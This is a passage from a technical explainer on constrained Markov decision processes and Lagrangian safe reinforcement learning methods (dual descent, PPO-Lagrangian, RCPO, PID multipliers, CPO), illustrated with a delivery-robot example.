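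The program also needs a single discount factor, because $x$ includes the discount. Szepesvári cites Eugene Feinberg's result that checking whether any stationary policy meets the limits can be NP-hard when the constraints have different discount factors.

### Stationary policies are enough

Altman's result on stationary policies implies that, under expected-cost limits, a policy that also depends on past events, such as one that slows down after every crash, never does better than the best stationary policy.

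Szepesvári's proof starts with an arbitrary policy, which may use the whole history, and computes its occupancy measure $x$. Dividing $x$ by its state totals, as above, gives a stationary policy $\pi'$. Once $\pi'$ is fixed, the flow equations have one unknown per state, the total time spent there, and they have exactly one solution because $\gamma < 1$. The state totals of both policies satisfy these equations, so they must be equal. Both policies also divide the time in each state among the actions in the same way, so they have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same expected reward and costs. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) gives the same result for a broad class of infinite state spaces.

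The two policies can still differ in when costs occur and how much they vary between runs, so the result does not apply to budgets that must hold in every run.

### The best policy may have to randomize

The robot has only two deterministic stationary policies. Always choosing fast breaks the limit, and always choosing slow earns 4, compared with the 6.67 it can earn by using a weighted coin to choose between fast and slow. The robot needs this randomization with just one constraint, although Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomization with having several.

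The reason is geometric. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the set of all occupancy measures as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, where the corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function on a polytope has a maximum at some corner, which is why an ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. A cost limit removes part of the polytope and creates new corners between the old ones. For the robot, the polytope is a line segment from always slow to always fast, and the limit cuts it at 4/9.

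The same picture shows how much randomization is necessary. At a corner, the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of flow equations plus the number of cost limits. Each state the agent visits has at least one positive unknown, so with $m$ cost limits the agent needs at most $m$ extra actions across all states. A robot with a thousand states and one cost limit needs to randomize in at most one state.

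That state may recur, so the agent could keep randomizing forever. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if the agent may use different rules at different steps, some optimal policy stops randomizing after some step. For the robot that makes endless trips with $\gamma = 0.9$, one such policy goes fast on the first five trips, goes fast on the sixth with probability 0.59, and goes slow after that. This policy has the same occupancy measure as tossing the 4-in-9 coin before every trip. But its crash probability is 0.2 on each of the first five trips, which a designer may not want even though the discounted total is within the limit.

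### The best policy depends on the starting distribution

The starting distribution matters in a CMDP because the states share a cost limit, so cost incurred in one state leaves less for the others.

In the original version of Szepesvári's example, only the first step counts. Let $\beta$ be the fraction of starts on the left. If $\beta$ is at least one half, the best policy moves with probability $(1-\beta)/\beta$ on each left start. This probability depends on $\beta$, so no single stationary policy is best for every $\beta$.

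The dependence disappears if the agent gives enough weight to the future. Moving right gives a second reward of $-1$ immediately and $1$ at every later step, for a total of $-1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = (2\gamma-1)/(1-\gamma)$. If $\gamma$ is at least 1/2, this total is not negative, so the agent can always move.

In general, a designer has to solve the program again whenever the starting distribution changes. Tercan and Ozay show how to tell whether this is worthwhile. They use the dual variables for the constraints from the first solution to calculate an upper bound on the best reward under a new distribution. In the version of the example where only the first step counts, solving for $\beta = 3/4$ gives a bound of $2(1-\beta)$ for every other $\beta$. This bound is exact when at least half of the starts are on the left, but when only a quarter are, the bound is 1.5 and the best possible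 reward is 1. The designer must separately check that the old policy still meets the limits.

An agent that remembers where it started can use a separate policy for each starting state. If the limits are achievable from every starting state, this approach meets them for any starting distribution, but it requires solving a separate problem for each state. It also gives up the reward that comes from offsetting risky starts with harmless ones.

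If the objective is a long-run average instead of a discounted total, the starting state often doesn't affect the average. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) gives the linear program for this case. It assumes that the transition probabilities are known and "unichain", meaning that under any stationary policy the agent ends up circulating in the same set of states wherever it began.

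### Deterministic policies are hard to find

Some designers do not want a policy that randomizes. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Szepesvári says that random decisions are hard to explain and account for, although pseudorandom numbers can make them reproducible.

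Ruling out randomization makes the problem much harder. Feinberg showed in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. Even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. Szepesvári proves this using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a set of towns joined by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

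Suppose there are four towns. The agent starts at home and incurs a cost of 1 each time it leaves home, with discount factor $\gamma = 1/2$. If it returns every four steps, the total discounted cost is $1 + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{256} + \cdots = 16/15$, or about 1.07. If it returns every three steps, the total is 8/7, and if it never returns, the total is 1. Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, can force the total to be exactly 16/15, so the agent must return every four steps.

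A deterministic policy always leaves a given town by the same road, so if it reached any town twice before getting home, it would repeat the same loop forever. A policy that returns after exactly four steps must therefore have visited all four towns once, so checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints amounts to solving the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Randomized policies avoid this difficulty because they can reach an average of 16/15 by mixing shorter and longer routes, even if no such round trip exists.

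The proof needs two constraints, because with only one, checking feasibility means minimizing a single cost, which is an ordinary MDP with a deterministic solution. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with one constraint, but McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a nearly optimal one for fixed-length episodes, answering a question open for nearly 25 years.

The algorithm reverses the problem by searching for the lowest-cost policy that earns at least a given reward. It adds a demand to each state, which is the reward the agent must still earn from there, and rounds the demands to limit how many there are. Because it rounds rewards and not costs, the policy stays within its cost limit and loses only a little reward. The method handles either a single limit on expected cost or a single cost limit that must hold in every run. It does not extend to several such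 constraints, for which even approximating the best deterministic policy is provably hard.

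## The Lagrangian method and what it guarantees

The linear program is impractical when there are too many states or when the agent does not know the transition probabilities. The Lagrangian method avoids both problems. It penalizes each unit of cost, as a fixed penalty does, but adjusts the size of the penalty until the cost meets the constraint.

### From a limit to a price

For a CMDP with one cost, the Lagrangian is

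$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda \,\big( J_c(\pi) - d \big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ converts units of cost into units of reward. The Lagrangian subtracts $\lambda$ from a policy's reward for each unit of cost above the limit and adds $\lambda$ for each unit below it. With several costs, each has its own multiplier and term.

If $\lambda$ is fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so maximizing $L$ means solving an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$. If the delivery robot goes fast on a fraction $f$ of its trips on a dry floor, then

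$$L = (4 + 6f) - \lambda\,(0.02 + 0.18f - 0.1) = 4 + 0.08\lambda + (6 - 0.18\lambda)\, f.$$

The last bracket is positive when $\lambda$ is below 33.3, so the robot should always go fast below that value and always go slow above it. This is why the robot behaved so differently under penalties of 30 and 40 per crash in the earlier example.

The dual function $D(\lambda)$ is the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach at a given price. For the robot,

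$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda) = \max\,(10 - 0.1\lambda,\; 4 + 0.08\lambda).$$

For every $\lambda \ge 0$, $D(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on $J^\star$, the best reward possible within the limit. The Lagrangian subtracts a penalty from the reward, and this penalty is zero or negative for any policy that respects the limit. Such a policy's Lagrangian is therefore at least as large as its reward. For the robot, $\lambda = 20$ and $\lambda = 50$ both give a bound of 8. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest bound. For the robot this is $\lambda = 33.3$, where the two lines cross and $D$ is 6.67, the same reward the linear program gave.

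The optimal Lagrange multiplier is also the extra reward per unit increase in the crash limit. Here it is 33.3, so raising the robot's limit by 0.01 crashes per trip would let it go fast on another 5.6% of trips and increase its average reward by 0.33 per trip.

### The dual update

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out that the dual problem is easy in two respects. It has only as many unknowns as there are constraints, and $D$ is convex because it is the maximum of many straight lines, one for each policy. Gradient descent can therefore find the minimum. The slope of $D$ at $\lambda$ is $d - J_c(\pi_\lambda)$, where $\pi_\lambda$ is a best policy at that price, which leads to the following algorithm, called dual descent:

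1. Train a policy to maximize the reward $r - \lambda c$.
2. Measure its expected cost $J_c$ and apply the dual update, $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$.
3. Return to step 1 with the new multiplier.

The multiplier rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under, and the step size $\eta$ sets how far it moves. The agent can do all of this by trial and error, without knowing the transition probabilities.

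Training a policy to completion before each multiplier update is slow, so most algorithms alternate between small updates to the policy and the multiplier. Researchers call these primal-dual methods because the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier is the dual variable.

### Why the duality gap is zero

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of $D$ and $J^\star$. If it were large, even the best multiplier would be of little use for solving the constrained problem. Convex problems usually have no gap, but a CMDP is not convex in the policy because the expected return depends on products of the probabilities of successive choices. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is still zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy strictly satisfies every constraint.

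Their proof first shows that the best reward is a concave function of the cost limit. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits gives the occupancy measure of a third policy. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy's reward and cost are exactly halfway between those of the other two. It therefore meets the halfway limit, and the best reward at that limit is at least the average of the best rewards at the two original limits. Given this concavity, a standard theorem of convex analysis rules out a gap.

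The robot's best reward rises in a straight line from 4 at a limit of 0.02 to 10 at a limit of 0.2, and then stays flat. If the robot may not randomize, it earns 4 at every limit from 0.02 up to 0.2 and 10 from 0.2 onward, so its best reward is not a concave function of the limit. The dual function stays the same, because always fast or always slow is a best policy for every value of the multiplier. At a limit of 0.1, its minimum is still 6.67, so the duality gap for a robot that may not randomize is $6.67 - 4 = 2.67$.

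### The role of strict feasibility

Strict feasibility, or Slater's condition, requires that some policy satisfy every constraint with room to spare. The robot meets it by always going slow, which keeps it 0.08 crashes per trip below the limit. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) called the assumption strong, since a designer can presumably choose any limits.

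The robot example shows what happens when no policy meets the limit with room to spare. If the limit is 0.01, no policy can meet it, and the dual update raises the multiplier forever. If the limit is exactly 0.02, the always-slow policy only just meets it. The duality gap is still zero, as linear programming theory guarantees for any finite CMDP that has a solution, but every multiplier of 33.3 or more is optimal, so the optimal multipliers have no upper bound.

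Strict feasibility supplies such a bound. Suppose a safe policy earns $J_{\text{safe}}$ and stays below the limit by $\xi$. At the best multiplier $\lambda^\star$ its Lagrangian is at least $J_{\text{safe}} + \lambda^\star \xi$. No policy's Lagrangian can exceed $D(\lambda^\star)$, which equals $J^\star$ because there is no gap. Therefore

$$\lambda^\star \le \frac{J^\star - J_{\text{safe}}}{\xi}.$$

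For the robot, this bound is $(6.67 - 4)/0.08 = 33.3$, which is exactly the best multiplier. Ding and colleagues use a bound of this kind to cap the multiplier during training. A designer who does not yet know $J^\star$ must use the highest possible reward instead. For the robot that reward is 10, which gives a cap of 75. If the limit were 0.03, only 0.01 above the crash rate of the slowest policy, the cap would be 600, although the best multiplier would still be 33.3. Since the convergence guarantees depend on the cap, they are much weaker when the limit is barely achievable.

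### Policies limited to a neural network's form

When there are too many states for a table, the policy is usually a neural network, which cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues assume that, for any policy, some setting of the network's weights gives action probabilities that differ from it by at most $\delta$ in every state, summed over the actions. They show that the resulting error in the occupancy measure is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, even though small errors can build up over a long run. The value of the dual problem then falls short of $J^\star$ by an amount at most proportional to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, with a factor that grows with the multipliers. They conclude that using a network has "(almost) no price".

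The reviewer who questioned strict feasibility in the NeurIPS reviews thought this was exaggerated, because $\gamma$ is usually close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound on the occupancy measure is 1. This guarantees almost nothing, since even two occupancy measures that don't overlap differ by only 2 on the same scale. The reviewer also doubted that training would find the accurate weights even where they exist.

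Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use are not flexible enough for the theorem to apply, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. If the robot could choose any speed, such a network could make it drive at a medium speed with some noise, but could not make it choose randomly between fast and slow while avoiding the speeds in between.

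They also tested coarse policies on a simulated grid, where an agent had to cross a river by one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When the training step found the exact best route for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, the duality gap fell almost to zero. With a single policy-gradient step, it shrank more slowly. They then made the policy treat blocks of neighbouring squares alike, and the gap grew with the size of the blocks. With the largest blocks, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

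### The right price does not pick out the right policy

Dual descent finds a multiplier at which $D$ is close to $J^\star$, with an error that depends on the step size and on how well each round of training goes. The designer needs a policy, but this guarantee covers only the value of $D$.

With a penalty of 33.3 per crash, a fast trip scores $10 - 33.3 \times 0.2 = 3.33$ and a slow trip scores $4 - 33.3 \times 0.02 = 3.33$, so every mixture of the two scores the same. An algorithm that trains the robot with exactly this penalty may return the correct mixture, which goes fast on 4 trips in 9, or it may return always fast, which crashes twice as often as the limit allows. With any other penalty, the only best policy is always fast or always slow, so no penalty makes the correct mixture the only best policy.

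The dual update does not converge either. Suppose the robot applies it after every trip, using the average crash rate for the speed it chose, with a step size of 10. The multiplier rises by $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ after a fast trip and falls by $10 \times 0.08 = 0.8$ after a slow one. Starting from zero, the robot makes 34 fast trips before the multiplier passes 33.3. It then repeats a nine-trip cycle: slow, fast, slow, slow, fast, slow, fast, slow, fast. Four of the nine trips are fast, so the average reward of 6.67 and the average of 0.1 crashes per trip are exactly right. But if the designer stops the algorithm at any point and keeps the current policy, the robot will either always go fast or always go slow. A smaller step size makes the multiplier swing less, but the policy still switches between always fast and always slow.

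If every solution of a CMDP randomizes, solving the penalised problem at the best multiplier can return a policy that does not solve the CMDP, because the penalised problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Ding and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that solving the penalised problem at that multiplier is enough.

Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy does equally well on average. A player still has to play all three moves equally, because the opponent could exploit anything else. In a CMDP, the multiplier plays the opponent's role. The always-fast policy is optimal when the multiplier is 33.3, but the multiplier would rise in response.

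*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two constraints. An agent moves between a base and two sites it must monitor. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every decision solves the problem, spending a third of its time in each place.

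The penalised version gives a reward of 1 for each step at the base and $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ for each step at a site. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the sites. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and larger than $\lambda_2$, the agent stays at the first site forever, and likewise for the second. The best multipliers are both 1, but then every place gives the same reward and every policy is optimal, including those that never visit one of the sites. Finding the right policy among them is as hard as solving the original problem.

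Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such cases are common because CMDPs often need randomization. The exception they identify is when only one policy is best at $\lambda^\star$, since that policy must be the solution. For example, with a limit of 0.25 crashes per trip, the robot's best multiplier is zero and always fast is the only best policy, but the limit then has no effect.

### Averaging the policies

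Since the averages come out right, one remedy is to save every policy from training and pick one at random to deploy. Many of the guarantees for primal-dual methods apply only to this mixture. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that storing the policies takes a lot of memory and that the constraint holds only on average over the random choice. Suppose a company equips 900 delivery robots this way and each robot draws its policy once. About 400 of them will always go fast and crash on one trip in five, which exceeds the limit even though the fleet as a whole meets it.

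Drawing again before every trip would solve this for the delivery robot, because it amounts to tossing the 4-in-9 coin. But a task that never ends has no natural moment to draw again. In a small problem, the designer can instead average the occupancy measures and convert the result into a single policy. This is much harder with neural networks because, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note, the guarantee applies to an average of policies, and averaging the networks' weights does not produce that average.

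### Making the last policy converge

Other remedies change the algorithm so that the policy at the end of training, the last iterate, is itself close to optimal.

Szepesvári proposes updating the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly. He tested this on a problem with one state and two actions, much like the robot's. The policy converged to the correct mixture, but it oscillated and converged at a rate he found worrying. When he swapped the speeds, the multiplier converged but the policy kept swinging between its extremes. He says that nearly all papers on learning in CMDPs that use two speeds do it this second way. It suits the theory of dual descent, which needs a policy that keeps up with the multiplier, but it leaves the designer with a bad policy.

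A more common approach is to break the tie by adding a small bonus for randomness to the reward. The usual bonus is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, multiplied by a weight $\kappa$. The robot's best response to a price then changes smoothly instead of jumping:

$$f(\lambda) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6 - 0.18\lambda)/\kappa}}$$

With $\kappa = 1$ and a multiplier of 34.6, the only optimal policy is to make 4 trips in 9 fast. The dual update also converges, and with a step size of 10, each update closes about 8% of the remaining distance once the multiplier is close. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the policy responds so abruptly to changes in the multiplier that the same step size overshoots every time. In larger problems the bonus reduces reward somewhat, so the designer wants a small $\kappa$, but that requires small steps and slows training.

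Many of these methods also add a term that pulls the multiplier toward zero, which stabilises it but leaves the policy slightly over the limit. With a weight of 0.0001 on half the squared multiplier, the robot would have about 0.003 more crashes per trip than its limit allows. Ding and colleagues prove that tightening the limit a little to compensate can bring the last policy within the original limit.

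The paper also proposes an "optimistic" method that needs no bonus. At each step, it predicts where the policy and multiplier are heading, then updates both using the predicted values. In theory, its error shrinks exponentially, but the rate depends on the problem and can be very slow. The proof requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state. In the paper's experiment, an ordinary primal-dual method oscillated and its last policy violated the constraint, while the last policies of the optimistic and regularised methods satisfied it.

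Another way to break the tie is to penalise the squared distance between the policy's total expected cost and the limit, as in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). With a Lagrange multiplier of 33.3, the robot's score becomes 6.67 minus a multiple of $(J_c - 0.1)^2$, at least near the limit, so the 4-in-9 mixture is the only best policy. But because the penalty depends on the total expected cost, the training step no longer has a fixed reward for each action. The method still works with neural networks, and on simulated robot-control tasks it performed about as well as established algorithms that have had much more engineering work.

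The table compares the work needed under each guarantee to bring both the lost reward and the excess cost below $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | What the agent knows | Work needed | Extra work for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, entropy bonus | Exact values | $1/\varepsilon^{6}$ policy updates | 1,000,000 times |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | Exact values | $1/\varepsilon^{6}$ policy updates | 1,000,000 times |
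| Lu and colleagues, entropy bonus, one policy update per price | Exact values | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ policy updates | About 3,200 times |
| Lu and colleagues, entropy bonus, near-complete training at each price | Exact values | $1/\varepsilon^{2}$ policy updates | 100 times |
| Tran and colleagues, entropy bonus with exploration | Only what it observes | $1/\varepsilon^{6}$ episodes | 1,000,000 times |

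*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, from October 2026, has the strongest results for an agent that can compute the value of each policy exactly. Unlike many earlier results, they don't require every state to be a possible starting state, and they hold for any number of constraints. Lu and colleagues update the policy only once for each setting of the Lagrange multipliers, which works because the multipliers change only slightly each time. If the policy starts close to the best one for the first setting, it can stay close to the best one as the multipliers change. With two updates per setting, the exponent falls from 3.5 to 2.75, and with three, to about 2.4.

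The paper illustrates the difference with a choice between two actions, one that earns reward and one that satisfies the constraint. The best policy takes the first 30% of the time and the second 70%. An ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating, while the paper's method settled on the right mixture. The larger tests had only 21 and 25 states, and the paper leaves large control tasks to future work.

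The problem is harder when the agent has to explore an unknown environment. For this case, *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of episodes needed from the order of $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ to $1/\varepsilon^{6}$. Its algorithm deliberately overestimates the value of actions it has little data on, so that the agent tries them. The paper also gives the first guarantee of this kind for large environments in which the agent estimates values from features of the state instead of keeping a table. The guarantee covers only the final policy, so policies tried during training may still break the limit.

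*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends last-iterate convergence to deterministic policies, up to an additional error term. This is useful to designers who do not want a randomized policy, but it is little help for the delivery robot, which needs one.

### Keeping the dual update running

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead accept the switching. They treat the multiplier as part of the state and train a single policy $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$ on many values of $\lambda$, so that it learns a best response to every value. During deployment, the agent keeps applying the dual update and feeds the current multiplier to the policy. The robot's policy is to go fast if the multiplier is below 33.3 and slow otherwise. The update then produces the nine-trip cycle without a coin flip or stored policies.

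If the multiplier starts at zero and never falls back to zero, it equals the step size times the total excess cost so far. For example, if a robot has a multiplier of 34 and a step size of 10, its expected crashes have exceeded the limit by a total of 3.4. When the excess gets large enough, the robot slows down.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under strict feasibility, bounded costs and unbiased cost measurements, the long-run average cost meets every limit with probability 1. The average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ is the largest amount by which the cost of a single step can differ from its limit. In a test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

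Primal-dual training could also run continuously during use, since its averages are correct too. However, the agent has to relearn its policy whenever the multiplier crosses a threshold, so it reacts more slowly than an agent that has already learned a response to every multiplier value and can switch at once. In the three-place monitoring problem, the policy switched about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier had passed 1. During that delay, the multiplier kept rising and the agent went further over its limit.

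The guarantee concerns only long-run averages, so it allows the robot's 34 fast trips at the start. The robot never makes up for the 3.4 extra crashes, but their effect on the average shrinks as it makes more trips. A larger step size would end this phase sooner but weaken the guarantee on reward. If the robot learns from actual crashes instead of known crash rates, $B$ is 0.9, and at a step size of 10 the guarantee allows a loss of reward of up to 4.05 out of 6.67. At a step size of 0.1, the possible loss is 0.04, but the robot would make over 3,000 fast trips before slowing down, with more than 300 extra crashes.

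A designer can avoid most of these crashes by starting the multiplier at 33.3 instead of zero. However, the designer must know the right value in advance, and 33.3 is correct only when the floor is dry.

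## Training an agent with a Lagrange multiplier

When an agent has a neural network policy and learns only from its own experience, the designer usually adds a Lagrange multiplier to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) describes proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the most widely used algorithm for this purpose. The combination is called PPO-Lagrangian.

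### The training loop

PPO is a policy-gradient method, which means that it makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. One round of PPO-Lagrangian works like this:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the reward advantage $A_r(s,a)$ of each recorded action, which is how much more reward it leads to than the policy's average from that state. Estimate the cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ in the same way. The averages come from two extra networks, called critics, which learn to predict the total reward and total cost still to come.
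3. Combine the two advantages into $A = (A_r - \lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$. Update the policy by raising the probability of actions with a positive $A$ and lowering the probability of the others.
4. Average the total costs of the episodes to get $\hat J_c$, and apply the dual update to the multiplier, with this estimate in place of the true expected cost.
5. Train the critics on the batch, discard it and start again.

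Suppose the delivery robot tosses a fair coin before each trip on a dry floor to choose between going fast and going slow. It earns 7 on average, so the reward advantage is +3 for fast and −3 for slow. Its crash rate is 0.11, so the cost advantage is +0.09 for fast and −0.09 for slow. With a multiplier of 20, the combined advantage of going fast is $3 - 1.8 = 1.2$ before the division, and the robot learns to go fast more often. With a multiplier of 40, the combined advantage is $3 - 3.6 = -0.6$, and the robot learns to slow down.

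PPO keeps each policy update small. If $\rho$ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, the algorithm maximizes the average of $\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 0.8, 1.2)\,A\big)$, where "clip" keeps $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once an action's probability has moved by 20% in the desired direction, moving it further doesn't increase this objective. The policy therefore needs many rounds to respond fully to a change in the multiplier.

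The division by $1+\lambda$ comes from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020). Without it, a large multiplier would cause large, destabilizing changes to the network. Stooke et al. also update the multiplier before the policy, so that the policy update uses the latest cost measurement.

That measurement is noisy. If the robot's true crash rate is exactly 0.1, the rate it observes in a batch of 100 trips is typically off by 0.03. The multiplier will therefore keep moving even when the policy is exactly right.

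### One critic or two

An earlier algorithm, reward-constrained policy optimization (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), needs only one critic. It subtracts the penalty from the reward at every step and trains the critic on the result, $r - \lambda c$. RCPO is easy to add to existing algorithms. It also works for constraints that a critic cannot learn directly, such as a limit on a motor's average torque. In that case, the critic learns from a discounted sum of the torques, while the multiplier update uses the actual average.

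The critic's predictions become outdated whenever the multiplier changes, which is why Stooke and colleagues use separate critics. RCPO deals with this by making the critic learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. Tessler and colleagues prove that the algorithm then converges to a policy that meets the limit, if every local minimum of the discounted cost also meets it. They do not prove that this policy earns the most reward. Because the multiplier changes slowly, the agent may also break the limit for a long time before the penalty takes full effect.

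Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots that had to keep their average torque below 25%. RCPO ended slightly over the limit on three of them, reaching 26.7% at most. None of the four fixed penalties they tried met the limit on the humanoid. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, a fixed penalty of 0.1 held torque to 13.9% but earned a reward of about zero, compared with 1,547 for RCPO.

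RCPO did less well on the walking robot. An agent trained with no penalty used 24.6% torque, which was already within the limit, and earned a reward of 3,364. RCPO used 25.2% and earned 592. An ideal method would have ended with a multiplier of zero and matched the unpenalized agent.

### Controlling the multiplier like a thermostat

Under the dual update, the multiplier peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. By then the multiplier is too high, and the cost keeps falling well below the limit before the multiplier comes down. Badly tuned integral controllers, which respond only to the accumulated error, behave the same way.

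Stooke and colleagues borrow the standard remedy, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta = \hat J_c - d$ is the current excess, $I$ is the accumulated excess, and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term disappears when the cost returns to the limit, which damps the swings. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is still rising toward the limit. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the rule reduces to the ordinary dual update.

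They tested it in Safety Gym, including on a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints. With the ordinary update, costs oscillated or overshot in most environments. Raising $K_I$ to 0.1 stopped this on one of the hardest tasks, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes. The agent almost ignored the cost in some rounds and the reward in others, and its final reward fell. With $K_I = 0.001$ and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the agent kept learning. Across four environments, the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training for every $K_I$ below 0.1.

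This method adds two coefficients to tune and needs some smoothing, because the derivative term reacts to noise as well as to real changes. The right coefficients also depend on units. If the delivery robot's designer counts its reward in cents instead of dollars, the correct multiplier rises from 33.3 to 3,330. Stooke and colleagues handle this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient, so that a multiplier of 1 always gives the two equal influence. With this rescaling, multiplying or dividing the rewards by 10 made almost no difference to learning.

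*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach with a controller that estimates the combined effect of everything that disturbs the cost and compensates for it. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this method. The paper reports less oscillation than with either update, but only in simulation.

### Replacing the loop with a constrained step

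Constrained policy optimization (CPO), from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, calculates a new multiplier from scratch in every round. If $\theta_k$ stands for the network's current weights, the update solves a small constrained problem:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\theta} \quad & g^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) + b^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \le 0, \\
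& \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_k)^\top H\,(\theta - \theta_k) \le \delta.
\end{aligned}
$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the slopes of reward and cost with respect to the weights, so the first two lines maximize the reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. The last line keeps the new policy close to the old one, in a "trust region" where the straight-line predictions are reasonably accurate. If no policy in that region meets the limit, CPO uses that round only to reduce the cost.

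The delivery robot's policy can be described by its share of fast trips, $f$. A robot that chooses between fast and slow trips by tossing a fair coin ($f = 0.5$) exceeds its crash limit by 0.01, and its crash rate rises by 0.18 per unit of $f$. CPO would reduce $f$ by $0.01/0.18 \approx 0.056$, from 0.5 to 4/9, which is the exact solution. It would then stay there, whereas the dual update keeps switching between always fast and always slow.

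CPO has no multiplier step size or starting value to tune, but each update needs more computation, including a search for a step size that satisfies the estimated constraint. The estimates can still be wrong because they are accurate only near the current policy and depend on noisy cost measurements.

Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting excess. Even if CPO solves the trust-region problem without approximating the slopes, the new policy may exceed the limit by up to

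$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 140. A cost of 0 or 1 per step can never add up to more than 100 at that discount, so in this case the bound guarantees nothing.

A later variant handles the reward and the constraint in separate steps. In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) first update the policy to improve the reward, then move it to the nearest policy that meets the constraint. On several control tasks, they report over 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods.

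### Recognising faults in the training curves

Two plots show most of what can go wrong: the cost per episode and the multiplier, both over the course of training.

If the cost and multiplier curves both oscillate, with the multiplier about a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, the agent has the problem that PID control is meant to prevent. An average over many rounds can hide this. For example, a cost that swings between 0 and 50 can average 25 and so appear to meet a limit of 25.

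Overshoot appears as a single spike in cost. An untrained robot often has a low cost because it barely moves, so the multiplier stays at or near zero. When the robot learns to move, the cost shoots past the limit before the multiplier has risen enough to hold it down. In one test by Achiam and colleagues, a four-legged agent trained with an ordinary multiplier stayed roughly within its limit until about round 350, when it learned to run and its cost spiked.

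Starting with a high multiplier isn't a reliable fix. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000 on simpler tasks, and the agent stayed within the limit but could lose much of its reward. A high initial value also doesn't help if the multiplier has already fallen by the time the agent discovers a rewarding but dangerous behaviour. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of these algorithms, warns that a large initial value or learning rate can lead to low reward, while a small one can lead to violations.

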